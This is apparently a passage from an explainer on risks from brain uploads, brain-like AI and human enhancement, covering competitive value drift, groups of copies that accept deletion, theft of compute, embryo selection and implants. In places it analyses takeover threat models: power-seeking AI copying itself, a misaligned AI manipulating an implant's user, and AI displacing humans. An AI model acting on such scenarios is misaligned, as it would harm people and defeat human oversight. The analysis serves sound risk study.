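In an upload economy, the uploads whose values let them work for the lowest wages would multiply fastest. Hanson therefore expects Darwinian evolution to become a powerful force again. Evolution is slow among biological humans because a generation takes decades and children often reject their parents' values, whereas a copied upload can work immediately and starts with exactly the original's values.

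Investors could speed up the process by lending to people with extreme or pliable values, since they would be the most likely to repay. Hanson thinks the winners would value life even when it was hard or short. They would give up "frills" that didn't make them more productive, and might not much mind if a failed copy was deleted. Few would raise children when they could copy adults instead. He doesn't expect them to become as poor as possible, because families that copied themselves merely for pleasure would eventually lose out to families that invested more carefully.

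This would be value drift across a population, and it could happen even if no individual's values changed. The bridge engineer could miss her husband as much as ever while ten million copies of someone who misses nobody took over her profession.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines uploads buying specialised programs to do parts of their thinking. An upload might first hand over her arithmetic, then her choice of words, then the management of her affairs. Standard programs that work well together could be cheaper than the corresponding parts of a human mind, so uploads who kept those parts would fall behind. The result might be an enormously productive economy in which nobody was conscious. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, lists our inability to become such "mindless outsourcers" as one thing that might prevent this future, but technology might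 well remove that inability.

In a milder version of Bostrom's future, minds remain conscious but do nothing except work. He suggests that humour, music and dancing may have flourished among our ancestors partly because they displayed qualities that are hard to fake. If employers could inspect an upload's abilities directly, the upload would gain less from such displays. Many of the things we enjoy evolved because they helped people leave descendants, and they could disappear once they no longer helped.

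Even a small disadvantage could eventually reduce a group of uploads to a tiny share of the population. Suppose two families of uploads start out equally large, but one ends each month 1 percent smaller than it otherwise would because its members spend time on music. After ten years the musical family makes up 23 percent of the combined population, and after 50 years about a quarter of 1 percent. It can survive with a shrinking share, and disappears only if its rivals bid up the price of hardware until its members can no longer afford to run, or if someone takes their hardware.

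The argument also assumes that the enjoyable parts of life make people less productive overall. An engineer who finds bridges beautiful may design better ones. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, raises the question of whether happiness helps people work harder. It adds that employers would probably select uploads who like working, and that uploads would be free of some present causes of misery, such as injury. The workers in Hanson's economy might therefore be fairly content. But employers would keep them content only while it raised output, and nobody knows whether the most productive mind would be a happy one.

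Bostrom thinks only global coordination could reliably prevent this kind of loss. A country that protected music by law could lose ground to one that didn't. He calls the necessary authority a "singleton", meaning a single decision-maker at the highest level, which might be anything from a democratic world government to a dictatorship.

AI built from scratch could have the same effect, perhaps sooner. Sotala argues that AI systems with no duty to respect human life and property might outcompete systems designed to protect people. He compares them to Spiegelman's monsters, strands of viral RNA that lost most of their genes in a laboratory that supplied everything they needed to multiply. An AI might never have a love of music, in which case that love would be lost when the AI displaced the people who had it. The guest blogger in Scientific American warns that uploads might never be conscious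 at all, so replacing living people with copies, however faithful they seemed, could immediately remove all feeling from the world.

### Groups of copies that accept deletion

Copies that cared more about one another's work than their own survival would have a large advantage in such a market. Shulman expects these groups, which he calls superorganisms, to make up most of the population if nobody regulates copying. When wages barely cover the cost of computers, even a modest gain in productivity lets a group outbid its competitors for them. Uploads who insisted on staying alive could not pay for the computers they ran on.

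Members of such a group wouldn't need unusual beliefs about personal identity. Shulman points out that a soldier willing to die once for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her projects. Even someone who cared only about her future selves would have reason to make her copies care equally about one another, because she would care about them all.

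A superorganism could also fund research that other uploads couldn't. Suppose a company finds a way to make the engineer more productive. If each improved copy made as many copies as she could, wages would soon drop and the company would never recover its costs. Copies with a shared aim could agree to limit their numbers and spend the profits on the next improvement, without needing a court to enforce a patent.

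A government could forbid all this within its own borders, but Shulman doubts the ban would last. If economies with superorganisms doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed them could gain a decisive economic and military lead over one that didn't. Other governments might then drop their rules to keep up.

Superorganisms could also weaken deterrence. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one populated by self-concerned individuals and the other by a superorganism. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. The self-concerned individuals each face a 90 percent chance of death, so they have a strong reason not to attack. The superorganism's copies can treat the same losses as ordinary deletion and use the conquered territory to replace their dead. If their numbers doubled every month after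 the war, they would recover their original population in less than four months.

The example assumes that enough factories and saved copies survive the war. That may be optimistic. *The Age of Em* suggests that most uploads would live in a few huge cities, and the guest blogger in Scientific American notes that a few large bombs could destroy nearly all of them. A rival could also threaten things the copies do care about, such as their shared project or the archive from which they restart. But governments have spent decades learning to deter people who fear death, and much of that experience might not apply to the copies. Hanson sees less reason for alarm. He treats soldiers with backups as another case of cheap labour, but that gives little indication of whether attack or defence would have the advantage.

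*Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson's reply to Shulman, argues that ordinary contracts and property rights would achieve most of the gains in productivity. An upload could agree before copying that each copy would start with certain resources and end when she could no longer pay to live. Farmers have long faced starvation when their land didn't provide enough food, and they could still cooperate with neighbours without sharing all their values. Hanson also observes that people and animals share values strongly in small groups and much less in large ones. His argument gives good reason to doubt that one family of copies would absorb a whole economy. It answers the war example less well, because a copy who has agreed to end if she goes bankrupt has not agreed to die in a nuclear war.

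Inside a country, superorganisms could make tyranny permanent. A government could fill its army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal official, and replace each copy after a short time so that none developed doubts. Shulman notes that there could be one such copy for each of the other residents. The copies could also enforce a liberal constitution, so the outcome would depend on who chose the official.

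Superorganisms could also make treaties easier to keep. Suppose two hostile states agree not to develop a dangerous technology. Each sends copies of a trusted official to a joint team that inspects both countries. The inspectors can send home only short public messages and are regularly reset to an earlier saved state, so they can report a violation without carrying away military secrets. If many states joined, the arrangement could grow into a singleton. Shulman concludes that superorganisms would make it easier for a single authority with objectionable values to take control of the world, but would also reduce the risk of the unrestrained competition that worries Bostrom.

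Shulman's 2010 seminar *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* applied the argument to intelligent software in general. The argument may be stronger for AI built from scratch, since its makers could try to leave out the fear of death rather than search for a person who lacks it.

### Stolen computers

Thieves who hijack computers today can use them to send spam or mine cryptocurrency, and in a world of uploads they could also use them to run uploaded minds. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the danger of emulation is closely connected to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing power, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing power is easy to steal.

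A state that stole computer hardware could immediately run more uploads on it, and those uploads could help steal more. Suppose a state has 1,000 uploaded hackers who capture enough machines each week to double their number. After ten weeks there are 1,024,000 of them. Conquest could also become easier to sustain. An army that conquers a country today has to govern a population that probably hates it, whereas a state that captured a rival's data centres could delete the rival's uploads and run uploads of its own loyal citizens in their place, perhaps within hours.

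Neither state could then feel safe, even if neither wanted a war. Each would know that its workforce, and possibly its army, could change sides overnight, and that whoever attacked first would have more machines for the next attack. A government that didn't trust its defences might strike early. If computers were hard to break into, it could safely wait to find out what its rival intended.

Uploads would also be vulnerable to theft. Hanson warns that pirates who stole just one copy of an upload could duplicate her millions of times and torture the duplicates into working for them in secret. The torture would leave no physical marks. He expects uploads to be somewhat paranoid as a result, and to prefer bodies with "skulls" that destroy their contents if anyone breaks in.

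AI built from scratch would create the same instability, since it too could run on captured machines. It might be more destabilizing, because an efficient AI could run many more copies on the same hardware than an upload could. *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on the forum of the science fiction project Orion's Arm, adds that capable AI, if it came first, would probably find uploads fairly easy to hack or enslave. Stealing an ordinary AI model might harm its owner and the public, but it would not wrong the model unless the model could suffer.

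### Why a later arrival could be more sudden

Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Suppose a company that succeeds today can afford to run 1,000 uploads. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a 20-year delay allows ten doublings, and the same money would run 1,024,000 uploads on the first day. Employers and governments might have years to adjust as the numbers grew if emulation arrived today, but only weeks if it arrived 20 years later.

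Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated 100,000 possible futures. In each one, emulation required enough computing power within a project's budget, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Sandberg then calculated how many uploads $1 million would buy on the day emulation first succeeded. When computing power arrived last, it was never more than one. When scanning or neuroscience arrived last, the most typical numbers were below 1,000, but a long tail of cases reached billions or more.

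Computing power came last in 56 percent of the futures, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. Sandberg warns that the model largely combines his own guesses, so the percentages aren't very reliable. The difference in how much warning each case gives is more informative. If researchers are waiting only for faster computers, they can already emulate small animals, and the public will see human emulation coming. If they are waiting for a discovery about neurons, it could come suddenly after decades of apparent failure, with vast amounts of hardware ready to use.

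Hanson adds that delay could increase inequality. If copies are cheap and fast when uploading begins, the first few dozen people to upload could gain much more experience than those who upload later. With that advantage, billions of their copies could fill nearly every job. He also thinks a more sudden transition would make war more likely.

The guest blogger in Scientific American instead sees a case for holding back the research until people better understand whether uploading is wise. Delay would be useful if governments spent the time securing computers and settling the rights of copies. If they did neither, the main change would be in the price of hardware. The case for early emulation also addresses only the dangers of emulation itself, and the effect on AI could matter more.

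A similar overhang can arise with AI built from scratch. Training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so the machines that trained it can then run a great many copies. But developers usually train with about as much hardware as they can afford, and they release weaker models along the way. That gives the public more warning than a sudden discovery about neurons would.

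Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more uploads would then exist at the start. If scanning comes last, the first person scanned could supply copies for the whole economy before anyone else was ready. But if thousands of scans already exist when neuroscientists fill in the missing knowledge, thousands of different people can start running at the same time, and no single set of values has a head start. However, this order makes neuroscience the last obstacle, and in Sandberg's model some of the most sudden arrivals happen that way, so a more varied population might require a more abrupt start. Eckersley and Sandberg describe the prediction as dependent on the scenario.

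### When openness helps

Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that publishing methods and code probably makes emulation safer if people can keep the computers that run uploads secure. Many groups could then start at about the same time, and none would have a long lead over the others. Outsiders could also look for errors in the code, including errors that leave an upload with a good memory but no conscience.

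If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, sharing the software for running uploads openly may increase the danger. A thief with stolen computers could get the software for free, and would then need only a scan of someone who would do the work willingly or could be forced to. Keeping the software secret would at least reduce the number of people able to use the computers they stole, although attackers who could break into any data centre could presumably steal the software too.

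Eckersley and Sandberg point to some arguments that computers can be secure enough, and tentatively favour open research and open-source code. Much the same considerations apply to publishing an AI model, except that its developers would be releasing a finished mind. A laboratory could publish its emulation software but keep every scan private, so nobody would be given a copy of the engineer.

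## Could enhanced humans pose the same danger?

Enhanced humans could do great harm, but they are unlikely to overpower everyone else in the way the AI risk argument describes. Nobody can copy an enhanced person overnight or run her at 100 times normal speed, and a genetically enhanced child takes two decades to grow up. The enhancements available in 2026 also bring only small gains. More plausible dangers are that a privileged minority would pull ahead of everyone else, that states would compete to enhance their citizens, or that faster science would put terrible weapons within more people's reach.

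### Choosing among embryos

People having in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises several eggs in a dish and places an embryo in the womb, can already buy embryo selection. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score. The score adds up many small genetic differences, each weighted by how closely it tracked IQ in studies of adults. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score, without altering its DNA.

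The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ is the product of two numbers. One is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, above the mean, which is 0.56 standard deviations for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The other is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) assumed this was 7.5 points, so choosing the best of ten embryos would gain 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 IQ points.

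A spread of 7.5 IQ points among embryos requires a score that captures everything genes contribute to IQ, as Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population, and about half of the genetic variation lies between siblings. If a score predicts a fraction r² of the variation in IQ, the spread among embryos is 15 × √(r²/2). A spread of 7.5 points therefore needs an r² of 50 percent, but the score that Karavani and colleagues tested on young Greek men predicted 4.3 percent of the variation.

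| Score | Variation predicted | Spread among embryos | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 50% | 7.5 points | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 4.3% | 2.2 points | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| One geneticist's estimate of the ceiling | 14% | 4.0 points | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Nucleus Genomics' claim, 2026 | 19%, adjusted | 4.6 points | 2.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |

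Karavani and colleagues also simulated ten embryos for each of 500 couples and found a typical gain of about 3 points, close to the 3.4 in the table. Doubling the gain would require either a score that predicts four times as much of the variation or about 1,000 embryos to choose from instead of ten.

The ceiling in the table comes from *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a geneticist's blog post that uses a large study of siblings to estimate how well the best possible score of the present type could predict IQ within a family. Nucleus, an American company, claims to have passed that ceiling. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company advertised a gain of 14 points in September, but this was the gap between the best and worst of ten embryos, and parents who would otherwise have used an average embryo gain half as much.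 The company also raised its figure to allow for errors in the short intelligence test it used. That correction is legitimate if the aim is to predict underlying ability, and it may explain why the figure exceeds the ceiling, but there is good reason to wait for independent tests. An advertising watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately identify the smartest embryo, and the company said it would appeal. In December 2025 the main American society for fertility doctors concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening.

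Even an accurate average is a poor guide to how a particular child will turn out. Karavani and colleagues work through a case in which parents of average IQ choose the best of ten embryos using a score that predicts 15 percent of the variation in IQ. Their child's expected IQ is 106, but it could easily be anywhere between 88 and 125, and she has about a one in four chance of falling below the population average. The researchers also looked at 28 large families whose children had grown up, using height, which scores predict much better than IQ. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families.

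Real patients would gain even less, because the best embryo may not survive storage or lead to a birth, and many couples get only two or three viable embryos from a cycle, according to Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026). *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, modelled these losses using records from two groups of IVF patients. With the best score available in 2016, the average gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

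None of these gains would take a child beyond the present human range. A family can repeat the process only once per generation, so at 3.4 points each time, it would need nine generations, or more than 200 years, to gain 30 points.

### Ten generations in a dish

Iterated embryo selection might shorten those two centuries to a year or so. Technicians would turn cells from the best embryos into new eggs and sperm, combine them, select the best new embryos and start again, without waiting for each generation to grow up. If each round gained as much as the first, ten rounds with the 2019 score would add 34 points. Later rounds would probably gain less, because selection would use up the available variation and the embryos would become less like the people scientists used to calibrate the score.

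EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* puts the theoretical gain in intelligence at several standard deviations, which would produce people more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), a note from an institute that studies AI risk, suggests that whole brain emulation may be the only other form of enhancement with effects this large. But nobody can yet reliably make human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which the method requires. The median estimate on one forecasting site is that the first baby from such cells will be born in 2033, and that baby would be the product of one round of selection at most.

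Repeated selection could also change traits that nobody meant to select. Karavani and colleagues warn that genetic variants associated with higher IQ are also associated with autism and anorexia, and that breeding dairy cattle and broiler chickens for production has given them serious health problems. A side effect too small to notice after one round could be severe after ten. Operators who select among altered uploads face a similar problem, but they could test each altered copy within hours, while the first thorough test of embryo selection would take place over a child's life.

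### Editing genes and taking drugs

Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA instead of choosing among embryos. A technician injects molecules that find a particular stretch of DNA and cut or rewrite it. Editing can introduce variants that neither parent has, so it has no obvious upper limit. In practice, though, an editor has to change the variants that affect intelligence, and geneticists mostly don't know which they are. Selection avoids this problem because the scores used to rank embryos can rely on genetic markers that are merely near those variants.

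Each correct edit would also add very little. If each edit raised IQ by a fifth of a point and had a 1 percent chance of causing serious damage elsewhere in the DNA, a hundred edits would add 20 points, but only 37 percent of embryos would escape damage. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* describes the technology of 2016 and 2017 as unable to make more than a few different edits at once. Children have since been born from edited embryos, but the scientist responsible was trying to protect them from HIV. No published evidence supports any particular gain in intelligence from editing. As with selection, parents could use editing only once per generation, unless they combined it with eggs and sperm made from stem cells.

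Drugs work much faster, because adults can take them. Stimulants such as methylphenidate and modafinil alter the chemical signals between neurons, which can help a tired or distracted person concentrate. Healthy, rested people generally gain little, and the effect fades within hours. The gains don't accumulate with daily use, and a double dose may impair thinking. No known drug takes a healthy person beyond the normal human range. If someone discovered one, a government could give it to all its scientists within weeks, whereas children selected as embryos in 2026 would start their research careers in about 2050.

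### Implants

A brain-computer interface connects neurons to a computer, usually through electrodes in or on the brain. The electrodes pick up electrical activity, and software learns which patterns correspond to an intention such as moving a hand to the left. In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the neck, became the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. He can use it to move a cursor, play games and design three-dimensional models. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* reports that 21 people had joined the company's trials by January 2026.

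The implant gives Arbaugh back an ability that most people already have. No evidence shows that an implant has made a healthy person more intelligent. Neuralink's two products are still meant to help people with paralysis and blindness (Priyadarshini, 2026, *Elon Musk says Neuralink's brain implants could help people with paralysis*). The company's president hopes to put a chip in an otherwise healthy person by 2030, but that hope is weak evidence of when it will happen.

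Implants could improve faster than any genetic method. Surgeons can replace the hardware in an adult, and engineers can update the software overnight. If an implant ever did part of a person's thinking, it would improve as computers improved, without having to wait for each new generation to grow up.

### Could enhanced people take over?

The first claim in the AI risk argument is that the new mind gains a large advantage over humanity. If iterated selection eventually produced a bridge engineer far more intelligent than any alive today, she might solve problems that no one in the profession could solve, but she would still have only 24 hours in a day. The company that ran 1,000 uploads at 100 times human speed got 100,000 person-years of thought in one year. To match that, a country would need to spend 25 years raising and educating 100,000 people like her.

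Cloning wouldn't remove this limit. A clone would share her genes but none of her memories or training, so the clone would have to learn engineering from the beginning. Enhanced scientists could improve the methods of enhancement and start a kind of intelligence explosion, but it would be very slow if each round took 25 years. Other people would have time to study the results, pass laws and copy the methods.

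An enhanced human would also be less likely than an AI to have goals that nobody recognised. She would inherit the evolved motives that worried Vinge, but she would also have grown up with parents and classmates who could tell her she was wrong. Such an upbringing offers only limited protection, since tyrants had childhoods too. A person many standard deviations beyond the present range might also find other people so slow that their opinions stopped mattering to her. But unlike an upload running at high speed, she could still talk with them without waiting 17 minutes for each answer.

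An enhanced person, like anyone else, might seek power and resist being locked up. A power-seeking AI can copy itself, and the copies would all share its goal. An enhanced person would have to recruit allies with goals of their own, any of whom might betray her. She would also need food, sleep and medical care, and she would eventually die.

Police and courts already know how to deal with clever, ambitious people, though they may do it badly when those people hold office. A genetically enhanced child would also take many years to become powerful enough to defy the authorities. But enhancement would be harder to undo than the release of a faulty AI model, which a company can withdraw. No decent government could get rid of a generation of enhanced children, and they might pass their altered genes to their own children.

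A high-bandwidth implant, one that carried information between brain and computer far faster than speech or typing, would weaken some of these limits.

| Limit | Genetic enhancement | High-bandwidth implant |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can copy the person | still applies | applies to the person, but not to the software |
| Thinking runs at the speed of neurons | still applies | applies only to what the brain does |
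| Growing up takes decades | still applies | no longer applies, because adults can have one |
| The person lives among others | still applies | weaker, if most conversation is with machines |
| The person depends on others | still applies | still applies, and includes whoever maintains the implant |

An implant removes the brain's limits only for the work that the computer does. An engineer with an implant could have the computer check a bridge design in a second, but he would still need as long as before to decide whether the bridge is worth building. His eyes already take in more than he can think about, so a faster connection alone would not make him understand faster. An implant could therefore give him an advantage comparable to an AI's only by letting an AI do most of the thinking.

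### Merging with AI

Some people hope that humans will merge with machines. In *The Merge*, Vance describes Musk as believing that Arbaugh may be an early sign of a future in which the two become one. The appeal is that if people became part of the most powerful minds, those minds would have less reason to push humanity aside.

The hope depends on the human part staying in charge. Suppose the colleague's AI proposes one design every second and he needs a minute to judge each one. He can make the AI wait, but then he will lose to a competitor whose AI doesn't have to. Or he can approve designs 60 at a time without properly reading them, but then the AI is making the decisions. More bandwidth would deliver the designs sooner, but he would still need a minute to judge each one.

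It also assumes that the AI's goals are compatible with his. Connecting a badly aligned AI to someone's brain would not improve its goals and might give it more influence over that person. Arbaugh's implant mainly reads signals from the brain, but Blindsight, which Neuralink is developing for blind people, is meant to send images straight to the visual cortex. An attacker or misaligned AI that controlled such a device could alter what its user saw. Someone who distrusts a chatbot can stop using it, but the colleague might not be able to tell which of his impressions came from the machine.

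A merger would protect humanity as a whole only if most people took part. If only a few thousand did, everyone else would face a small group with far more powerful AI, whether it ran inside the group's heads or in a data centre. So merging seems safe only after alignment has succeeded, which makes it a poor alternative to alignment. Supporters could reasonably answer that even an imperfect connection to an AI would help people supervise it by showing them more of what it was doing, but a good screen might provide much of the same benefit without surgery.

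### A privileged group

Enhancement could divide a society even without a takeover. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* warns of genetic haves and have-nots, and adds that current scores work poorly for people without European ancestry, who are underrepresented in the studies. Rich families of European descent, many of whom are already ahead, would therefore benefit first.

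How much this matters depends on the size of the gain. About 2.8 percent of American babies, roughly 100,000 a year, are conceived through IVF. If they would otherwise have the same range of IQs as everyone else, and selection gave each of them 5 extra points, about 380 would have an IQ above 145, compared with 135 without selection. The other 3.5 million babies born that year would include about 4,700 such people, so the selected children would be only a small part of the country's intellectual elite.

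A gain of 30 points would have a very different result. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests that couples might achieve roughly this gain if laboratories could make hundreds of eggs from their cells. About 16,000 of the selected children would have an IQ above 145, more than three times as many as in the rest of the population. If they later favoured their own children in education and marriage, a temporary lead could become hereditary.

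Parents might feel they had to join in. Fechtel (2026) argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that embryo-screening companies put pressure on parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. If children are competing for a fixed number of university places, a gain shared by all of them would leave each with the same chance as before, and their parents would have paid for it. That objection doesn't apply to every benefit of intelligence. If more capable doctors find a cure for a disease, patients can recover without making anyone else worse off.

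Defenders of enhancement can also point out that rich parents already buy tutors and houses near good schools, and that a government could subsidise embryo selection as it subsidises schooling. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated in 2016 that selection would cost about $1,500 plus $200 per embryo for people already having IVF. The cost and discomfort of IVF itself would be a more serious obstacle. Subsidies could make access fairer, but they wouldn't help people for whom the scores don't work.

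### Rival states

Governments have their own reasons to want more intelligent citizens. Shulman and Bostrom describe human abilities as an important influence on a country's economy and a major input to scientific progress. A state that expected its rivals to enhance their populations might decide it had to do the same, even if most of its citizens disliked the idea.

Laws on embryo selection already vary between countries. The United Kingdom prohibits selecting embryos for intelligence. When Karavani and colleagues reviewed the rules in 2019, China also did not permit selection for traits, and the United States left it largely unregulated. American companies have since begun offering trait selection. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes one of them, Herasight, which screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ as well as disease.

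A race to enhance children would be slow and visible. A government would need to enrol millions of parents, and its rivals could count the clinics. Those rivals would then have 20 years or more to respond before the first children were old enough to work in research or military planning. In a race between states with uploads or AI, they might have only weeks. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, even though they assumed a much better genetic predictor than anyone has. Implants or an effective drug could shorten the warning considerably, since a state could give them secretly to adults who already worked for it.

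### More people able to do great harm

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that raising intelligence could be catastrophic even if the enhanced people themselves were harmless. Their argument has four steps.

1. Scientific progress gives more people the means to cause irreversible destruction, for instance with an engineered disease.
2. A small minority of people are wicked enough to use those means.
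3. Cognitive enhancement would speed up scientific progress, so this minority would get them sooner.
4. Improving people's moral character is therefore urgent, and until we can do it safely we have a reason to oppose further cognitive enhancement.

Suppose that 1,000 people could build a weapon capable of ending civilisation, and that each has a one in ten million chance of using it in any year. The annual risk is one in 10,000. If better science and simpler tools raise the number to a million, the risk rises to almost 10 percent a year, even though no individual has become more likely to use the weapon. This danger does not depend on any of the four claims about AI. The engineer might publish a discovery meant to cure a disease, and a stranger of ordinary intelligence might use it to cause an outbreak.

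Fenton (2010) replies in *The perils of failing to enhance* that holding back enhancement has dangers too. The philosopher John Harris objects that the proposal would delay progress that saves lives. Gordon and Ragonese extend his objection in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. Nobody knows how to make people more just or altruistic with drugs or genes, and finding out would take a lot of difficult science. A ban on cognitive enhancement could therefore delay the moral enhancement that Persson and Savulescu consider urgent.

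*On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) questions whether cognitive enhancement can be separated from moral enhancement, arguing that making someone think better partly involves giving them certain moral goods. A scientist who couldn't be honest with herself about her evidence, for example, would not be thinking well. This is plausible for some virtues, but it doesn't remove the worry, because a careful and intellectually honest chemist can still be cruel.

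Greater ability also helps people prevent harm. The same science that makes an engineered disease possible can produce vaccines and early warning systems, and far more people would work on defence than on attack. Having more defenders may not be enough, though. In the example above, defences that stopped 99 of every 100 attacks would reduce the annual risk to about one in 1,000, still ten times the original level. They would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 to return the risk to that level. Whether they could would depend on the weapon. A vaccine can protect a population against a known disease, but no comparable defence exists against a large nuclear attack.

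The argument also seems to count against universal schooling. Fenton notes that Persson and Savulescu direct it at genetic engineering and drugs, but schooling has done far more than either to increase the number of people who can understand a biology textbook. Few would conclude that governments should have withheld schooling until their citizens became kinder. It is easier to defend the more modest conclusion that societies should restrict access to the most dangerous knowledge and materials, however people become able to use them. Those restrictions would also cover a person of ordinary abilities who got the instructions from a chatbot.

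## What about minds that are only partly human in origin?

A mind that is partly human in origin could be as dangerous as one built from scratch. An upload of a decent person is reassuring because it contains whatever made her care about others, and whatever kept her caring as she learned. A mind could be built using human neurons, human writing or the general layout of a human brain and still lack both.

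| Mind | What comes from people | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful upload | everything that shaped one person's behaviour | the hardware |
| Patched emulation | whatever the scan measured | trained parts that fill the gaps |
| AI that imitates one person | examples of what she did, perhaps with brain recordings | the process that produces the behaviour |
| Language model | the writing of millions of people | the process that produces the text |
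| Brain-like AI | some principles of how brains work | nearly everything else, including its goals |
| Laboratory-grown brain tissue | living cells | the training and surroundings |
| Joined minds | two or more whole people | the link between them |

### Brain-like AI

Engineers build brain-like AI by studying the brain and reproducing in a machine the features that seem to make it work well. Eth points out that when engineers can't tell how the brain does something, they can use any other method that does the same job.

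Brain-inspired AI attracts far more money than emulation. Flourish, which is developing models inspired by the human brain that should need much less power than large language models, reportedly raised $500 million (SiliconANGLE, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, 2026). Research aimed specifically at emulating brains probably gets only tens of millions of dollars a year. The company says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain. Customers would pay for lower electricity bills even if the models copied nothing in the brain related to kindness.

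Kindness may also be harder to copy than intelligence. On one account of the brain, the cortex (its folded outer layer) uses much the same learning method throughout, while a few thousand small groups of neurons elsewhere supply innate drives, such as those behind loneliness and compassion. An engineer who discovered the cortex's method could reuse it everywhere, but researchers would have to study the drives group by group. They now describe about ten groups carefully each year, and at that rate 3,000 groups would take 300 years. This account may be too simple, but if it is roughly right, engineers could build a machine that learns as people do long before they could give it human concern for others.

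### Three routes compared

In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that brain-like AI is more dangerous than an upload or a mind built from scratch. A mind built from scratch might have a tidy design that lets its makers choose its values. An upload would be untidy, but it would inherit the original person's compassion, if they had any. Brain-like AI would also be untidy, and it would have no original person to inherit compassion from.

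Eth agrees, and plots expected safety against similarity to the human brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety falls at first, as designs become messier and harder to align. It then rises steeply near a complete copy, because human values come with the rest of the brain.

The curve is a sketch that isn't based on measurements, but invented numbers can show what its shape implies. Let s be a mind's similarity to a human brain, from 0 to 1, and let its safety be 0.5(1 − s) + s⁸. The first term represents how easily its makers can shape it, and the second represents the values it inherits. A mind built from scratch scores 0.5 and a perfect upload scores 1. The lowest score, about 0.21, comes at a similarity of about 0.67. A mind with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.48, slightly less than one built from scratch.

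Large language models have weakened the case for the left side of the curve. Eth wrote in 2017, when it was natural to ask how programmers could explicitly specify fairness or happiness. Language models have since learned such concepts from text, but nobody designed their inner workings in detail, so they are untidy too. Brain-like AI may therefore be no harder to align than the systems companies already build.

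Treating similarity as a single quantity is also misleading, because it matters which parts of the engineer's brain the builders copied. A model could match nearly all of her brain but lack the small part that makes her sorry when she hurts someone, and a model that resembled her brain much less could include that part.

Eth thinks uploads should come before minds built from scratch, and Bostrom disagrees. Bostrom also worried that work on uploads might produce brain-like AI instead, since both depend on neuroscience. Eth accepts this as a general rule but makes an exception for nanoscale neural probes, hypothetical devices small enough to record large circuits from inside a living brain. Eth thinks an upload would need fine detail that only such probes could supply, whereas brain-like AI might need only general principles. Better probes would therefore help uploads more, though Eth concedes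 that they would also speed up brain-like AI.

### An emulation with trained parts

An almost complete emulation would probably fail to capture how a brain changes over time. Scientists have good equations for how neurons respond to one another within thousandths of a second. They understand much less well how synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and how new ones form over days and weeks. These slower changes depend on hormones, sleep, gene activity and protein production. The microscopes that show a synapse in full detail require dead tissue, so nobody can use them to watch the same synapse change.

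A laboratory could use machine learning to fill in the unknown rules, adjusting them until the whole model learned, remembered and worked well. A more ambitious project might scan only the regions that best distinguish one person from another, and train networks to stand in for the rest. The result would be a patched emulation. But many different rules would make the model work, and most would differ from those in the original brain. Usefulness is also easier to measure than likeness to a particular person, so training would tend to make the model more capable without making it more like that person.

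Suppose the bridge engineer's laboratory copies her wiring perfectly but trains a substitute for the slow changes, choosing the version that does best on engineering tests. During her first half minute, everything she does comes from the scan, including greeting her husband and spotting a bad weld in a photograph.

Suppose also that each day of experience changes 0.2 percent of the dispositions that guide her behaviour. After 30 seconds, less than a millionth of them have changed. After a month 6 percent have changed, after a year 52 percent, and after ten years more than 99.9 percent. At 100 times human speed, she goes through a year of experience in less than four days. The living engineer would have changed too, but her own brain would have determined how.

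In the upload's third month, a worker is injured because of a calculation she approved. When someone asks her about the accident that evening, she is horrified, because the scanned circuits still react as the engineer's did. The living engineer would have slept badly and checked her figures twice for the rest of her career. A year later, the upload still has the engineer's memories and manner, but remorse has not made her any more careful. The technicians chose the substitute for its test scores, and the tests never measured whether remorse had a lasting effect.

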